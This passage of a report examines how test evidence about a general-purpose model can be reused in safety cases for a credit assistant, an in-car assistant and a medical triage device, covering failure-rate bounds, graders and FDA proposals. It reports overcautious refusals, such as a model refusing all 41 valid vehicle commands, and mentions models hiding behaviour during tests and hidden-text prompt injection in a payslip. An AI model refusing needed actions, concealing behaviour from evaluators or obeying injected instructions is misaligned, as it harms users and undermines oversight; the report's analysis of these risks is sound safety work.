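McDermid and colleagues call the idea of deviation classes speculative. HAZOP works well for conventional systems because engineers know precisely what the system should do, such as what each pipe should carry. Nobody has specified how readily Model M should agree with people. A clinician could specify this for chest pain, but not for every subject on which someone might consult a general-purpose model. The amount of work is another obstacle. With twenty deviation classes, each product maker would have to fill in 80 cells for each flow, and a real product has more than one. McDermid and colleagues consider manual analysis intractable at this scale and want tools that inject simulated deviations into models.

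### One shared claim with four conditions of use

Suppose Model M's developer has tested it for unwarranted agreement. The developer's staff wrote 3,000 short conversations in which a user contradicts a document in the model's input. The model agreed with the user in 42 of them (1.4%). The true rate for conversations of this kind is probably between 1% and 1.9%, so the developer writes the following claim for the shared part.

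*Model M, version 1, endorses a user's false statement in at most 2% of the conversations that contain one, provided that:*

1. *the user types in English;*
2. *the model's input includes a document that contradicts the statement;*
3. *the user makes the statement only once;*
4. *the product maker's standing instructions contain nothing about agreeing with or supporting the user.*

The credit assistant does not meet condition 4 because the bank instructs the model to "support the officer's judgement". Someone probably added this line to make the drafts less argumentative. The bank can cite the claim if it deletes the line and its officers do not keep pressing the same point.

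The in-car assistant does not meet condition 1 because drivers speak to it. The carmaker could record the developer's test conversations with road noise in the background and run the test again. The new result would replace the 2% in the carmaker's safety case.

The triage assistant does not meet conditions 2 and 3. The patient is the only source of information, so when someone types that the pain is just heartburn, nothing in the model's input contradicts it. Frightened people also tend to ask for the same reassurance several times. Changing the settings would fix neither problem. The manufacturer needs a new test in which clinicians decide what the assistant should have questioned. It can reuse little more than the idea of the developer's test.

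A developer could avoid such failures by adding conditions until the claim was almost certainly true. SCSC's example of the result is "The system is safe on Tuesdays". Each extra condition makes the claim easier to defend but gives more product makers a reason to discard it.

A product maker that meets every condition must still check that the claim is strong enough. If loan officers make a false statement in 300 files a month, a 2% rate means that up to about six drafts repeat it, which a bank might be able to catch with spot checks. A device manufacturer aiming for fewer than one missed emergency in a thousand could not rely on such a rate without other safeguards. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), which draws on the engineering of critical systems, warns that these systems need orders of magnitude more confidence than everyday ones, and that everyday techniques do not scale to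 the rigour required. To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in a thousand, a tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure, and to show that it is below one in a million, about three million.

### The dispute over frontier-AI safety cases

Some developers of frontier AI, the most capable models, have started to publish preliminary safety cases. Feakins and colleagues argue that these depart too far from established practice, so they may not be suitable as a ready-made shared part. Advocates of these safety cases justify the method by its record in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, but Feakins and colleagues reply that this justification fails if developers do not also adopt the techniques behind that record. They criticize the reliance on tests of a finished model. They also object to separate safety cases for separate stages, such as a "pretraining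 safety case", because decisions at one stage affect the others.

That last objection could apply to any division of a safety case, including the one proposed here. But modules are part of established practice, and Ibrahim Habli, one of the paper's three authors, also led the work on the BIG Argument. The objection is strongest when nobody reconnects the parts. A reader of the bank's safety case should be able to trace the argument from a wrongful refusal to the developer's 3,000 conversations.

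Feakins and colleagues also criticise the focus on catastrophe. An influential framework by Clymer and colleagues defines the relevant harm as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Sycophancy, or unwarranted agreement, would usually fall outside that definition, although it can amplify bias and cause psychological harm. This is the most practical of the criticisms for a product maker, because a safety case written to that definition might not cover sycophancy at all.

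Defenders of frontier-AI safety cases can point out that engineers design an aircraft to a specification, whereas developers discover much of what a model can do only after training it. Lee and colleagues conclude that safety arguments for AI have to rest more on observed behaviour. This explains why the safety cases rely so heavily on testing, but they should still cover the development stage, because developers choose the training data and decide what to reward. Defenders can also cite Habli and colleagues, who write that some capabilities, such as hiding behaviour during tests, are worrying in any context, and that developers should show with high confidence that their models lack them. A safety case about such capabilities would then be a legitimate module of a product's safety case, but not the whole of it.

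The critics' own field is divided over at least one proposal, Clymer and colleagues' suggestion that a red team write a "risk case" to oppose the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues respond that the UK Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected risk cases, which their inventors had meant to replace safety cases. Yet McDermid and colleagues, again including Habli, had written a year earlier that arguing the two cases against each other might have considerable merit. GSN has symbols for challenging a claim and marking it as defeated.

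Feakins and colleagues acknowledge significant rigour in the developers' evaluation methods and expect many of safety engineering's quantitative methods to work poorly for AI. The evidence for traditional safety cases is also thin, so departing from them is not necessarily a step backwards. The criticism about development still stands, and a developer can act on it. In Feakins and colleagues' sample argument, each hazardous event has controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. Model M's claim about unwarranted agreement currently rests only on the 3,000 conversations. To follow the sample argument, the developer would add a record of how it avoided rewarding flattery in training and a plan for collecting new cases after release.

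## Testing whether a result holds in another sector

A test result transfers when it remains valid in a context of use other than the one where the developer obtained it. For each claim in the shared part, a product maker can reuse the result as it stands, reuse it after extra testing, or set it aside and run a new test. The maker should record its reasons, because a company short of time has a motive to decide that every result transfers.

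### A transfer test for each claim

The product maker starts from the result's row in the inventory, adds what the developer counted as a failure, and compares the test with its own product on five points:

1. Direction of harm: is every outcome that the developer counted as safe also safe here?
2. Inputs: do the test prompts resemble what the product will receive?
3. Users: do they have similar knowledge, motives and habits?
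4. Surrounding software: are the instructions, filters, tools and speech recognition the same?
5. Consequence of error: how bad is one failure, and how many a year are tolerable?

The product maker can reuse a result unchanged only if nothing important differs between the sectors. If the direction of harm differs, the score is useless, though the product maker can regrade the model's answers if the developer kept them. If the inputs, users or software differ, the product maker needs extra tests that cover the difference, or a new test if there is little overlap. If the only difference is that the consequences of failure are worse, the result is still valid but may be too weak, so the product maker needs more trials or another safeguard.

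The first question is whether the same kind of error causes harm in both sectors, because the answer alone can settle whether the result holds. Suppose the developer gave Model M 1,000 unclear requests and recorded 980 successes, counting a refusal or a clarifying question as a success. In the bank, a refusal leaves the loan officer with perhaps twenty minutes of writing. In the car, a driver who feels faint and mumbles "get us off the road" needs the assistant to act. *From Intent to Action* (Afroze, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case in which a small model with a general safety instruction refused all 41 vehicle commands it should have carried out.

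Inaction can be harmful in medicine too. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on 100 cases based on real questions from doctors to specialists, along with 1,000 variants. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order a critical test. Recommending nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, compared with 2.9% to 24.6% for the systems' recommendations.

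A financial test can accidentally reward inaction. In *TraderBench*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) had twelve models trade cryptocurrencies on historical prices, both clean and manipulated. Seven models scored about 33 out of 100 under every condition. The researchers think these models probably looked immune to manipulation because they were barely trading.

Differences in inputs can be subtle. When Ramaswamy and colleagues added a relative's reassurance to borderline medical cases, OpenAI's health tool changed its triage advice in 13.3% of responses, compared with 3.3% without it. A developer that tested the tool only on patients' symptoms would miss this effect.

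The obvious software difference for the in-car assistant is speech recognition. *TRACE* (2026) describes CAR-bench, which tests in-car assistants with 58 tools and 19 policies, but its simulated driver communicates by text. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026), researchers spoke 30 commands into a laptop microphone so that transcription errors could reach the model.

### What a clean test shows about the failure rate

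Suppose the developer samples 3,000 prompts from everyday use of its own chat service, and reviewers find no answer that could seriously harm someone who acted on it. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate is *x*, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *x*)^*n*, the expression that *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) uses for failure-free runs. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

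*x* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For large *n* the bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. With 3,000 trials and no failures, the bound is 0.1%. Engineers have long used this kind of test on software, and *Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system* (2022) notes that the safety standard IEC 61508 recommends it.

The same 0.1% gives a very different yearly total for each product. If the bank drafts 20,000 credit decisions a year, the evidence is compatible with up to 20 seriously harmful drafts, which a second officer might catch. If the triage assistant holds a million conversations a year, it is compatible with seriously harmful responses to up to 1,000 patients, many of them alone. If half a million cars each receive 400 commands a year, it is compatible with seriously harmful responses to up to 200,000 commands, or nearly 550 a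 day. These are upper limits, not forecasts, and the true number could be zero.

To bring the car's limit down to 200 a year, the carmaker would need a bound of one in a million, which takes about three million clean trials. At one minute per answer, reviewers would need 50,000 hours to check them. Adding a separate safeguard is usually less work. If independent driving software blocks 99 of every 100 dangerous commands, the model needs a bound of only one in ten thousand, or about 30,000 clean trials. The carmaker would then have to show that the software blocks 99 in 100, including the commands that Model M tends to get wrong.

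### Reweighting to a new mix of inputs

The 0.1% bound applies to the developer's mix of prompts. Suppose only 30 of the 3,000 prompts resembled a medical emergency, 600 were other health questions, 45 concerned loan files and none was a driving command. The bound would be 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 9.5%, for emergencies and 6.4% for loan files. The test would give no bound for driving commands.

A bound of 9.5% is too high even to show that Model M matches existing tools. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found that these tools recommended too little urgency in 2% to 17.2% of assessments. The device manufacturer wants to claim fewer than one missed emergency in a thousand, so it needs about 3,000 emergency cases with no misses, regardless of how many other prompts the developer has tested.

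If a test reports failures for each group of inputs (stratum), a product maker can adjust the overall failure rate to its own mix. It multiplies each stratum's rate by that stratum's share of the product's inputs, then adds the results. For example, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a study of respiratory questions, reports that ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 7 of 150 responses (4.7%). The rate was 4 of 50 (8%) for high-risk questions and 3 of 100 (3%) for the rest. If high-risk questions make up 10% of a product's use, the expected rate is 0.1 × 8% + 0.9 × 3% = 3.5%. If they make up 60%, it is 6%.

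Each bound from a clean test has its own chance of being wrong, so combining them takes slightly more care. With two strata, a cautious method is to calculate each bound at 97.5% confidence, using 0.025 in the formula instead of 0.05. For the triage assistant, this gives bounds of 11.6% for emergencies and 0.6% for other health questions. If a tenth of its conversations are emergencies, the weighted total is 1.7%, which is 17 times the figure in the developer's report. This total is somewhat pessimistic because it assumes the worst in both strata at once.

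Reweighting corrects only the proportions. If the developer's 30 emergencies were tidy textbook descriptions, giving them more weight would not make them resemble messages from frightened patients.

### What breaks the calculation

The formula assumes independent trials, but testers often reword the same prompt many times, as Ramaswamy and colleagues did with their emergency cases. In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, results for versions of the same case had a correlation of 0.5 to 0.85. On this scale, 0 means the results are no more alike than results for different cases, and 1 means they are identical.

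When each case is tested in *m* versions with a correlation of *r*, a standard correction is to divide the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. If Model M's 3,000 prompts were 300 originals in ten versions each, a correlation of 0.5 would leave the equivalent of about 545 independent trials and a bound of 0.55%. Statisticians designed this correction for averages, so it is rough for rare failures. Counting only the 300 originals is safer and gives a bound of 1%. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) offers a more formal method, in which assessors state their beliefs about the correlation before testing and calculate the lowest confidence consistent with those beliefs.

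The formula also assumes that real inputs come at random from the same pool as the test prompts. A dishonest loan applicant instead searches for inputs that work. If one hidden instruction in 100,000 gets through, a random test will probably miss it, but an applicant who finds it can use it every time and sell it to others. The bank needs red-team results for this risk.

A model can also pass a test without errors because the questions were in its training data. To see how such contamination would affect scores, Wu and colleagues deliberately exposed two models to their public cases. Both then scored almost perfectly on those cases but not on the private ones. None of the models they were evaluating showed such a gap. *LiveClin* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids old test questions by using recent case reports, on which the best of 26 models scored 35.7%. These cases are also complex,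 so the low score doesn't measure the effect of contamination alone.

Many developers use AI models as graders. If a grader catches only 80% of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate from 3,000 clean trials rises from 0.1% to 0.125%. But a grader built on Model M might overlook a dropped "not" every time, and then a clean result would not be evidence that the fault is absent. The developer can test the grader by planting 100 answers with known errors and counting how many it finds.

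Graders also disagree with one another. Yuan and colleagues had three AI graders score the same GPT-5.2 answers. On questions that required financial facts, the scores ranged from 49.4 to 78.2. The scores for cryptocurrency trading, which depended mostly on measured returns, differed by only 0.3 points. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) reports that one grader gave about twice the average score for social harm.

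Written criteria seem to help graders agree with physicians. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), scores from a grader with a detailed rubric correlated at 0.54 with physicians' scores, compared with 0.26 for a grader without one. Wu and colleagues' grader, which matched answers to lists of actions rated by physicians, agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. When assessors are still unsure how to classify a failure, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) recommends calculating the confidence under each possible classification and using the lowest.

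A change to the prompt, tools or training can make an earlier result irrelevant. Wu and colleagues found that a prompt asking for more complete advice improved general-purpose models but made specialised clinical tools worse. When Yuan and colleagues let one model reason at length before answering, its score for finding financial facts rose from 14.4 to 40.5, while its trading score hardly changed. Fine-tuning (further training for a particular use) can improve safety. In *MedRiskEval* (2025), a medical version of Llama 3 had an average harmfulness score of 2.0, compared with 2.2 for the original.

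*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), a reply to Ramaswamy and colleagues, tested eleven model configurations in six answer formats. The measured rate of missed emergencies changed with the format, although the clinical advice did not. On the original prompts, six models missed 17% of emergencies, and every miss was in the asthma case described by symptoms alone. The clinician who audited the cases doubted that an emergency visit was the only defensible answer in that case. The reply does not overturn the 52% measured for OpenAI's tool, but it is a good reason not to apply that figure to other models.

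### How well general scores predict performance in a sector

The most direct evidence comes from medicine. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study of 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant received up to two of ten written scenarios and chose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would. The models, working alone from the full scenario, chose the right level 56.3% of the time on average. People using the models chose it less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group.

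The researchers then checked whether tests without real users would have predicted these results. They scored the models on 236 medical-exam questions about the same conditions, and the scores were largely uncorrelated with how well real users did. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%. Tests with AI-simulated users were only slightly more informative. When simulated users did ten percentage points better on a scenario, real users did only about two to three points better, with wide uncertainty.

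In 16 of 30 sampled transcripts, the person's first message left out necessary information, which helps explain the gap. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. But a device manufacturer would still need to test the triage assistant with people before relying on an exam score.

Newer models show a similar gap between knowledge and its use. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) tested ten models on 1,536 Chinese-language items written by physicians. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models scored 0.975 to 0.997 for knowledge of guidelines but only 0.182 to 0.447 on real-world laboratory scenarios. The models also ranked differently on the two, so the model with the best guideline knowledge might not be the best one for a hospital's patients.

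A model's general score is, however, a fair guide to how it will rank on another written test. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) estimated a general ability for each model and compared the resulting ranking with rankings in 56 subjects. The rankings were highly correlated for most subjects but differed substantially for a smaller set. The studies by Bean and colleagues and others concern a harder step, from written tests to decisions that depend on a person or on incomplete information. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) sensibly concludes that benchmarks are necessary but not sufficient. A good score cannot establish that a model is safe, though a poor one could rule it out.

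In finance, Yuan and colleagues compared twelve models' scores on GDPval, a test of professional tasks in 44 occupations, with their results in *TraderBench*. The correlation was 0.62 for finding financial facts, 0.36 for trading overall and 0.16 for cryptocurrency trading. With so few models, the true correlation for trading overall could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.8. The study therefore gives a bank no good reason to trust the GDPval score, but it doesn't prove that the score is useless. Trading is also quite different from drafting credit decisions, so the results may not apply to that task.

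General safety filters have a more consistent problem with financial rules. In *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (2025), Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues tested open-source filters on red-team data and found that the filters missed most of the risks specific to investment firms and capital markets. They also point out that the AILuminate benchmark accepts financial advice that includes a disclaimer, which might not satisfy the rules for a regulated firm. *Poly-Guard* (2025) measured filters with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed risks and false alarms. On one set of financial policies, Azure Content Safety scored 0 and LlamaGuard 2 scored 0.658. Neither study covers Model M's job at the bank, but both give the bank reason to test any general filter on its own rules.

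*DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) put four general-purpose models in control of a Toyota Corolla on a 127-metre course marked by cones. GPT-6 Astra finished on its second attempt, while Claude Fable 5.1 reached 45% of the course, Grok 4.6 reached 11% and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 6%. Although all four are advanced models, two failed to get round the first corner. Each model had one session of up to three attempts that shared a conversation, so the exact ranking could easily change. Each also ran on its own vendor's software, which may account for some of the differences. The invented in-car assistant has an easier job because it only passes commands to driving software.

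Testing every candidate model internally is expensive for a bank. Hudson (2026), who works at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, notes in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* that each model would first have to pass supplier, security and data-handling checks. Hudson instead groups 452 public benchmarks by the banking work they resemble and uses the results to screen models before the bank's own evaluation. The method gives more weight to widely reported tests, so a specialised compliance test may count for little even when it is the most relevant one.

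### Decisions for six items

The table applies the transfer test to six items in Model M's evidence file. Its decisions are about whether success rates transfer to another sector. Evidence of a failure transfers more easily, because one successful attack using a payslip shows every product maker that Model M can follow hidden instructions.

| Item in the evidence file | Triage assistant | In-car assistant | Credit assistant |
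|---|---|---|---|
| Negation test: 35 failures in 5,000 typed sentences | After extra testing with patients' own wording | After extra testing with speech and road noise | As it stands for typed files, if the configuration matches |
| Unwarranted-agreement test: 42 failures in 3,000 conversations | No; nothing in the input contradicts the patient | After extra testing with recorded speech | As it stands, if the bank deletes its "support the officer" instruction and officers do not repeat their claims |
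| Everyday prompts: no serious harm in 3,000 | After extra testing on about 3,000 emergencies | No; the sample has no driving commands | After extra testing; only 45 prompts concerned loan files |
| Unclear requests: refusal or question in 980 of 1,000 | No; regrade the answers, counting harmful refusals as failures | No; regrade the answers, counting harmful refusals as failures | As it stands; the officer can write the draft |
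| Red-team attack with hidden text in a payslip | No; patients upload no documents | No; test spoken instructions from passengers or the radio instead | After extra testing with the bank's filter and repeated submissions |
| High score on a medical exam | No; test with real users | No | No |

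## Using the evidence for a medical device

None of Model M's success rates transfers unchanged to the triage assistant, but a medical filing contains more than success rates. The device manufacturer also has to identify the software it relies on, work out how patients could be harmed and explain what prevents that harm. In the United States, it files with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Two international standards, ISO 14971 for risk management and IEC 62304 for software development, guide most of the preparation.

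### Risk management and "software of unknown provenance"

ISO 14971 defines risk by how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. The manufacturer sets limits on acceptable risk, lists the hazards, estimates the risk of each and compares it with those limits. It then adds controls where needed and keeps checking after sale. To estimate the likelihood of a harm, the manufacturer can estimate how often a dangerous situation will arise, then how often that situation will injure someone.

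An estimate of the harm from the dropped "not" might start from a million conversations a year, of which 100,000 are emergencies. Suppose that in 20,000 of those emergencies the patient writes a sentence in which a negation matters. At the developer's measured rate of 0.7%, Model M would drop 140 of those negations. If half of those errors led the assistant to recommend staying at home, and one in ten of the patients affected were seriously injured, there would be seven serious injuries a year. The developer can supply only the 0.7%, which comes from tidy typed sentences. If frightened patients' wording raised the rate to 3%, the estimate would be 30 injuries a year.

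The standard also ranks controls, with safer design first, protective measures second and warnings to the user last. A fixed set of questions about danger signs would therefore count for more than a line advising patients to see a doctor.

IEC 62304 sorts software into three safety classes by the worst injury a failure could contribute to. The triage assistant would be in class C, the highest, because a failure could contribute to a death. When manufacturers assign the class, they assume the software will fail, so a low failure rate reported by the developer doesn't change the class. A safeguard outside the software, such as a nurse who reads every exchange, could lower it.

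The standard's term "software of unknown provenance" covers components developed for general use rather than for a medical device, and components without adequate development records. Model M belongs in this category even if its developer has good records. The manufacturer must name the component and its exact version, state what it requires of the component, and list the hardware and software the component needs. It must also review the supplier's list of known faults and consider how each could endanger a patient.

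The developer's inventory can supply the model's version, configuration and known faults. But a fault in a language model is harder to deal with than a fault in ordinary software. If a supplier warns that a calendar function fails for dates before 1970, the manufacturer can block those dates. Model M drops a negation in 0.7% of sentences, and the manufacturer can't block those sentences because nobody knows in advance which they are. It therefore has to design the assistant on the assumption that the fault will occur.

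The manufacturer must also write the requirements for Model M itself. One requirement might be that the model preserves at least 99.9% of negations about danger signs. The developer has no reason to set such a figure, since it doesn't know which symptoms the assistant will ask about.

### The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices that use AI to generate text, images or other content. The FDA describes the paper as neither draft nor final guidance. In it, the agency proposes no change of policy, sets no expectations for the evidence in future filings, and leaves open whether it has the legal authority for the approaches it discusses. A manufacturer can learn from the paper what the FDA is considering, but it cannot claim to comply with it.

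Formal guidance could be years away. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), by the law firm Covington, points out that the FDA published a similar discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but issued key guidance only years after that.

FDA reviewers normally expect tests on a representative sample of inputs and outputs. According to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, the agency says generative AI may have too many possible inputs and outputs for this to be practical. It proposes to borrow from the assessment of doctors, who take examinations, practise under supervision and are periodically reassessed, although nobody tests them on every case they might meet.

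The FDA would assess the finished device as patients will use it, "not the foundation model standing alone", according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Innolitics is a consultancy that prepares companies' FDA filings, and "foundation model" is the agency's term for a general-purpose model. This severely limits reuse. The developer ran its negation test on Model M without filters, but the triage assistant adds standing instructions, fixed questions and filters, any of which could change the result.

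Evidence about the underlying model is still relevant. Digital Health Insights quotes the agency as wanting manufacturers to consider how to evaluate and monitor the device "and the underlying foundation model as applicable".

### The two-axis risk grid

The first axis of the FDA's proposed grid is what the software does. It runs from giving information without directing anyone, to directing a person's action, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting autonomously. The second axis is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output.

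Innolitics reproduces several of the agency's examples. Advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low on the grid, while advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain ranks high. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection carries less risk than autonomously ordering clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

The triage assistant directs action, and the consequences of an error can be severe. The manufacturer could not lower the assistant's position by rewording its output. The law firm Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) reports that the FDA may treat an output as directive even if it avoids words such as "should", and that adding "talk to your doctor" may make no difference. The agency also asks about conversations that begin with general information and move towards instructions.

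Sending patients to hospital unnecessarily is also a failure. If 900,000 of the assistant's yearly conversations are not emergencies and it sends 5% of those patients to hospital, it causes 45,000 unnecessary visits a year. The manufacturer therefore needs a limit on over-referral as well as its limit of one missed emergency in a thousand.

In *Regulating a Moving Target*, regulatory consultant Adrienne Lenz (2026) compares the grid to ISO 14971. Lenz reasons that as software becomes more autonomous, people oversee it less and a wrong output is more likely to cause harm, and that the second axis corresponds to severity. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because the grid doesn't include a failure rate. An assistant that misses one emergency in ten would have the same position as one that misses one in ten thousand. The developer's test results therefore cannot move the device on the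 grid, though the device's position would influence how much evidence the FDA wants.

Covington lists three questions the grid leaves open: which functions count as medical devices, how much evidence each part of the grid requires, and how the grid relates to existing device classes I to III.

Respondents disagree on the first of these questions. The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) draws on the views of device manufacturers and foundation-model providers. The Chamber, a business federation, supports the two axes, with refinements, but wants the FDA to keep "device" from covering tools outside the legal definition. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that chatbots need more oversight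 whether or not companies market them for health. The triage assistant would be a device under either view, but it might compete with general chatbots that are not reviewed as devices.

### Ten elements of benchmarking

The FDA uses "benchmarking" to mean testing the finished device on many cases without involving patients' care. The agency proposes ten elements, and a manufacturer would select those relevant to the device's use and risk. The table describes the elements as Innolitics reports them and adds what Model M's evidence file could contribute for the triage assistant.

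| Element | What it tests | What Model M's file offers |
|---|---|---|
| S.1 Recognising emergencies | Timely escalation, without false reassurance or needless alarm | Only 30 emergencies among 3,000 everyday prompts |
| S.2 Staying within scope | Resistance to hidden instructions, manipulation and drift; needless refusal also fails | The unclear requests, after regrading |
| S.3 Handling uncertainty | False confidence about contested or outdated information | Nothing |
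| E.1 Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, contraindications and drug interactions | A medical-exam score, as background only |
| E.2 Gathering information | Follow-up questions and premature conclusions | The unwarranted-agreement test, as a pattern for a new one |
| E.3 Working with numbers | Doses, unit conversions and implausible values | Nothing |
| E.4 Communication | Plain language, empathy, coercive wording and users' over-reliance | Nothing |
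| R.1 Robustness | Repeated runs, paraphrases and long conversations | The negation test, after repeating it with patients' wording |
| R.2 Performance across groups | Demographics, dialects, accents and literacy levels | Nothing |
| A.1 Multi-step action | Safe planning, noticing tool errors and human checkpoints | Not needed; the assistant only gives advice |

The FDA would expect manufacturers to set their methods and pass marks before testing. It also wants the people who judge the answers to be independent of both the manufacturer and the model's developer. It would apply the same rule to an AI grader, so Model M could not grade the triage assistant. Developers often grade their own tests, so even a perfectly relevant result from Model M's developer would need regrading by someone independent.

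Innolitics welcomes the possibility of shared benchmarks, which would let reviewers compare devices on the same scale. The FDA names three weaknesses of public benchmarks: a model may have seen the questions in training, scores may all approach the maximum, and the cases may not represent real patients.

Lenz finds a more basic gap in that the FDA doesn't discuss how to write requirements for software whose answers vary. Manufacturers set requirements at the start of design, and pass marks should follow from them. The manufacturer of the triage assistant would therefore itself have to justify its limit of one missed emergency in a thousand, perhaps from the record of nurses who give telephone advice.

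Setting the pass mark also means deciding how many errors to allow. In a test of 3,000 emergency cases, a single miss would raise the 95% upper bound to about 0.16%, which is over the limit. To be able to pass with one miss, the manufacturer needs about 4,750 cases, and it must choose that number in advance instead of adding cases until the result is good enough.

### Five forms of clinical confirmation

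Benchmarks may not predict what happens in clinical use, so the FDA would add what it calls clinical confirmation. Innolitics lists five forms, in order of increasing rigour and exposure of patients. For the triage assistant, they could work as follows:

1. Retrospective evaluation: the manufacturer runs the assistant on messages that patients sent to an advice service in the past.
2. Shadow deployment: the assistant reads live messages alongside a nurse, and the manufacturer records its advice without showing it to anyone involved in the patient's care.
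3. Standardised patient interactions: trained actors describe symptoms to the assistant.
4. Clinician adjudication: clinicians judge the assistant's advice in real cases.
5. Prospective study: patients use the assistant under a plan written beforehand, sometimes in a randomised trial.

The FDA says not every device would need a prospective study. When a question has no single correct answer, the agency suggests comparing the device with a clinical panel's consensus or with a median clinician. It also asks how large such studies should be.

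The first two methods each have a weakness as tests of the triage assistant. Patients who wrote to a nurse cannot answer the assistant's follow-up questions, so nobody learns whether the assistant would have obtained the missing facts. Actors can answer, but a script may lead them to volunteer details that a frightened person would forget. A prospective study is the surest way to detect the performance gap that Bean and colleagues saw between models working alone and people using them, because it can record what patients do after reading the advice.

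The agency also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics argues strongly that it should, because a study before sale measures one version at one time, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. The policy would save the firm's clients money, but the argument has merit for low-risk devices. It is much weaker for the triage assistant, because monitoring would detect a missed heart attack only after the patient had stayed at home. Lenz adds that the FDA's device centre has offered a similar trade in earlier guidance but has been reluctant to accept it in practice.

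### The proposed Foundation Model Device Master File

A device master file is a confidential file that a supplier submits to the FDA so that device manufacturers can cite it without seeing the supplier's secrets. In MedTech Dive, Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared it to the arrangement for drug capsules. The maker of a gel capsule may not want to give drug companies its recipe, but the FDA needs the recipe to assess any drug inside the capsule.

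The FDA asks whether developers of foundation models, and the platforms that provide access to them, could use its existing master-file programme in the same way. Filing would be voluntary. Hall Render gives the possible contents:

- the model's architecture and the origin of its training data;
- supported uses, known limitations and ways the model fails;
- results on health benchmarks, including results for different groups of patients;
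- safeguards;
- commitments about updates;
- whether audit logs are available.

Model M's developer would send the file to the FDA and authorise the device manufacturer to cite it in its own submission. The FDA's reviewers would read the file and the submission together. A second manufacturer could cite the same file with the developer's permission.

The FDA regulates devices rather than models, so the file would not authorise Model M for any medical use. Each manufacturer would still have to show that its own device is safe and effective.

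The arrangement would give FDA reviews the savings of a common evidence file without disclosing confidential details to customers. Reviewers would also work from the same facts for every device that uses Model M.

But a manufacturer cannot manage a risk it doesn't know about. If the developer records in the confidential file that Model M handles double negatives badly, an FDA reviewer will know this but the manufacturer may not, even though ISO 14971 and IEC 62304 make the manufacturer responsible for the analysis. The file would work better in two parts, so that the developer could restrict the architecture and training details to the FDA and give every licensed manufacturer the list of faults and the conditions of use.

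Developers may also decide not to file. The FDA, in a phrase Innolitics quotes, refers to their "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make a voluntary file useful. A developer would take on work and reveal secrets to a regulator without getting any approval in return. Innolitics thinks developers could advertise such files to attract medical customers. That would be persuasive if manufacturers could easily switch to another model, or if medical customers brought in enough revenue to justify the effort.

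A willing developer may not have to wait for new policy. Innolitics reports that in 2024 the FDA suggested, in its minutes of one of the firm's early consultations, using the existing master-file programme for a model that serves as a component in another company's device.

### What cleared devices reveal about their models

The closest precedent for the triage assistant is UpDoc, an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin. The FDA (2025) cleared it in December 2025 (K253281) through the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Patients can report their blood sugar, meals and symptoms by voice or chat. Separate software then calculates the dose from a clinician's treatment plan. By default, it changes a dose by no more than 20%, and if a patient reports a symptom that the plan doesn't cover,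 it locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

UpDoc's public documents do not mention a language model. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists both non-clinical performance and clinical studies as "Not applicable". The company did test the software, its cybersecurity and whether people could use it safely. In June 2026, six months after clearance, it announced that the product uses language models (Innolitics, *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*, 2026).

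After that announcement, however, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any device enabled by generative AI. The definition may explain this. The FDA has used the term for devices in which generative AI is "integral to the device's output or functionality", and it may regard UpDoc's conversation as a way to enter data.

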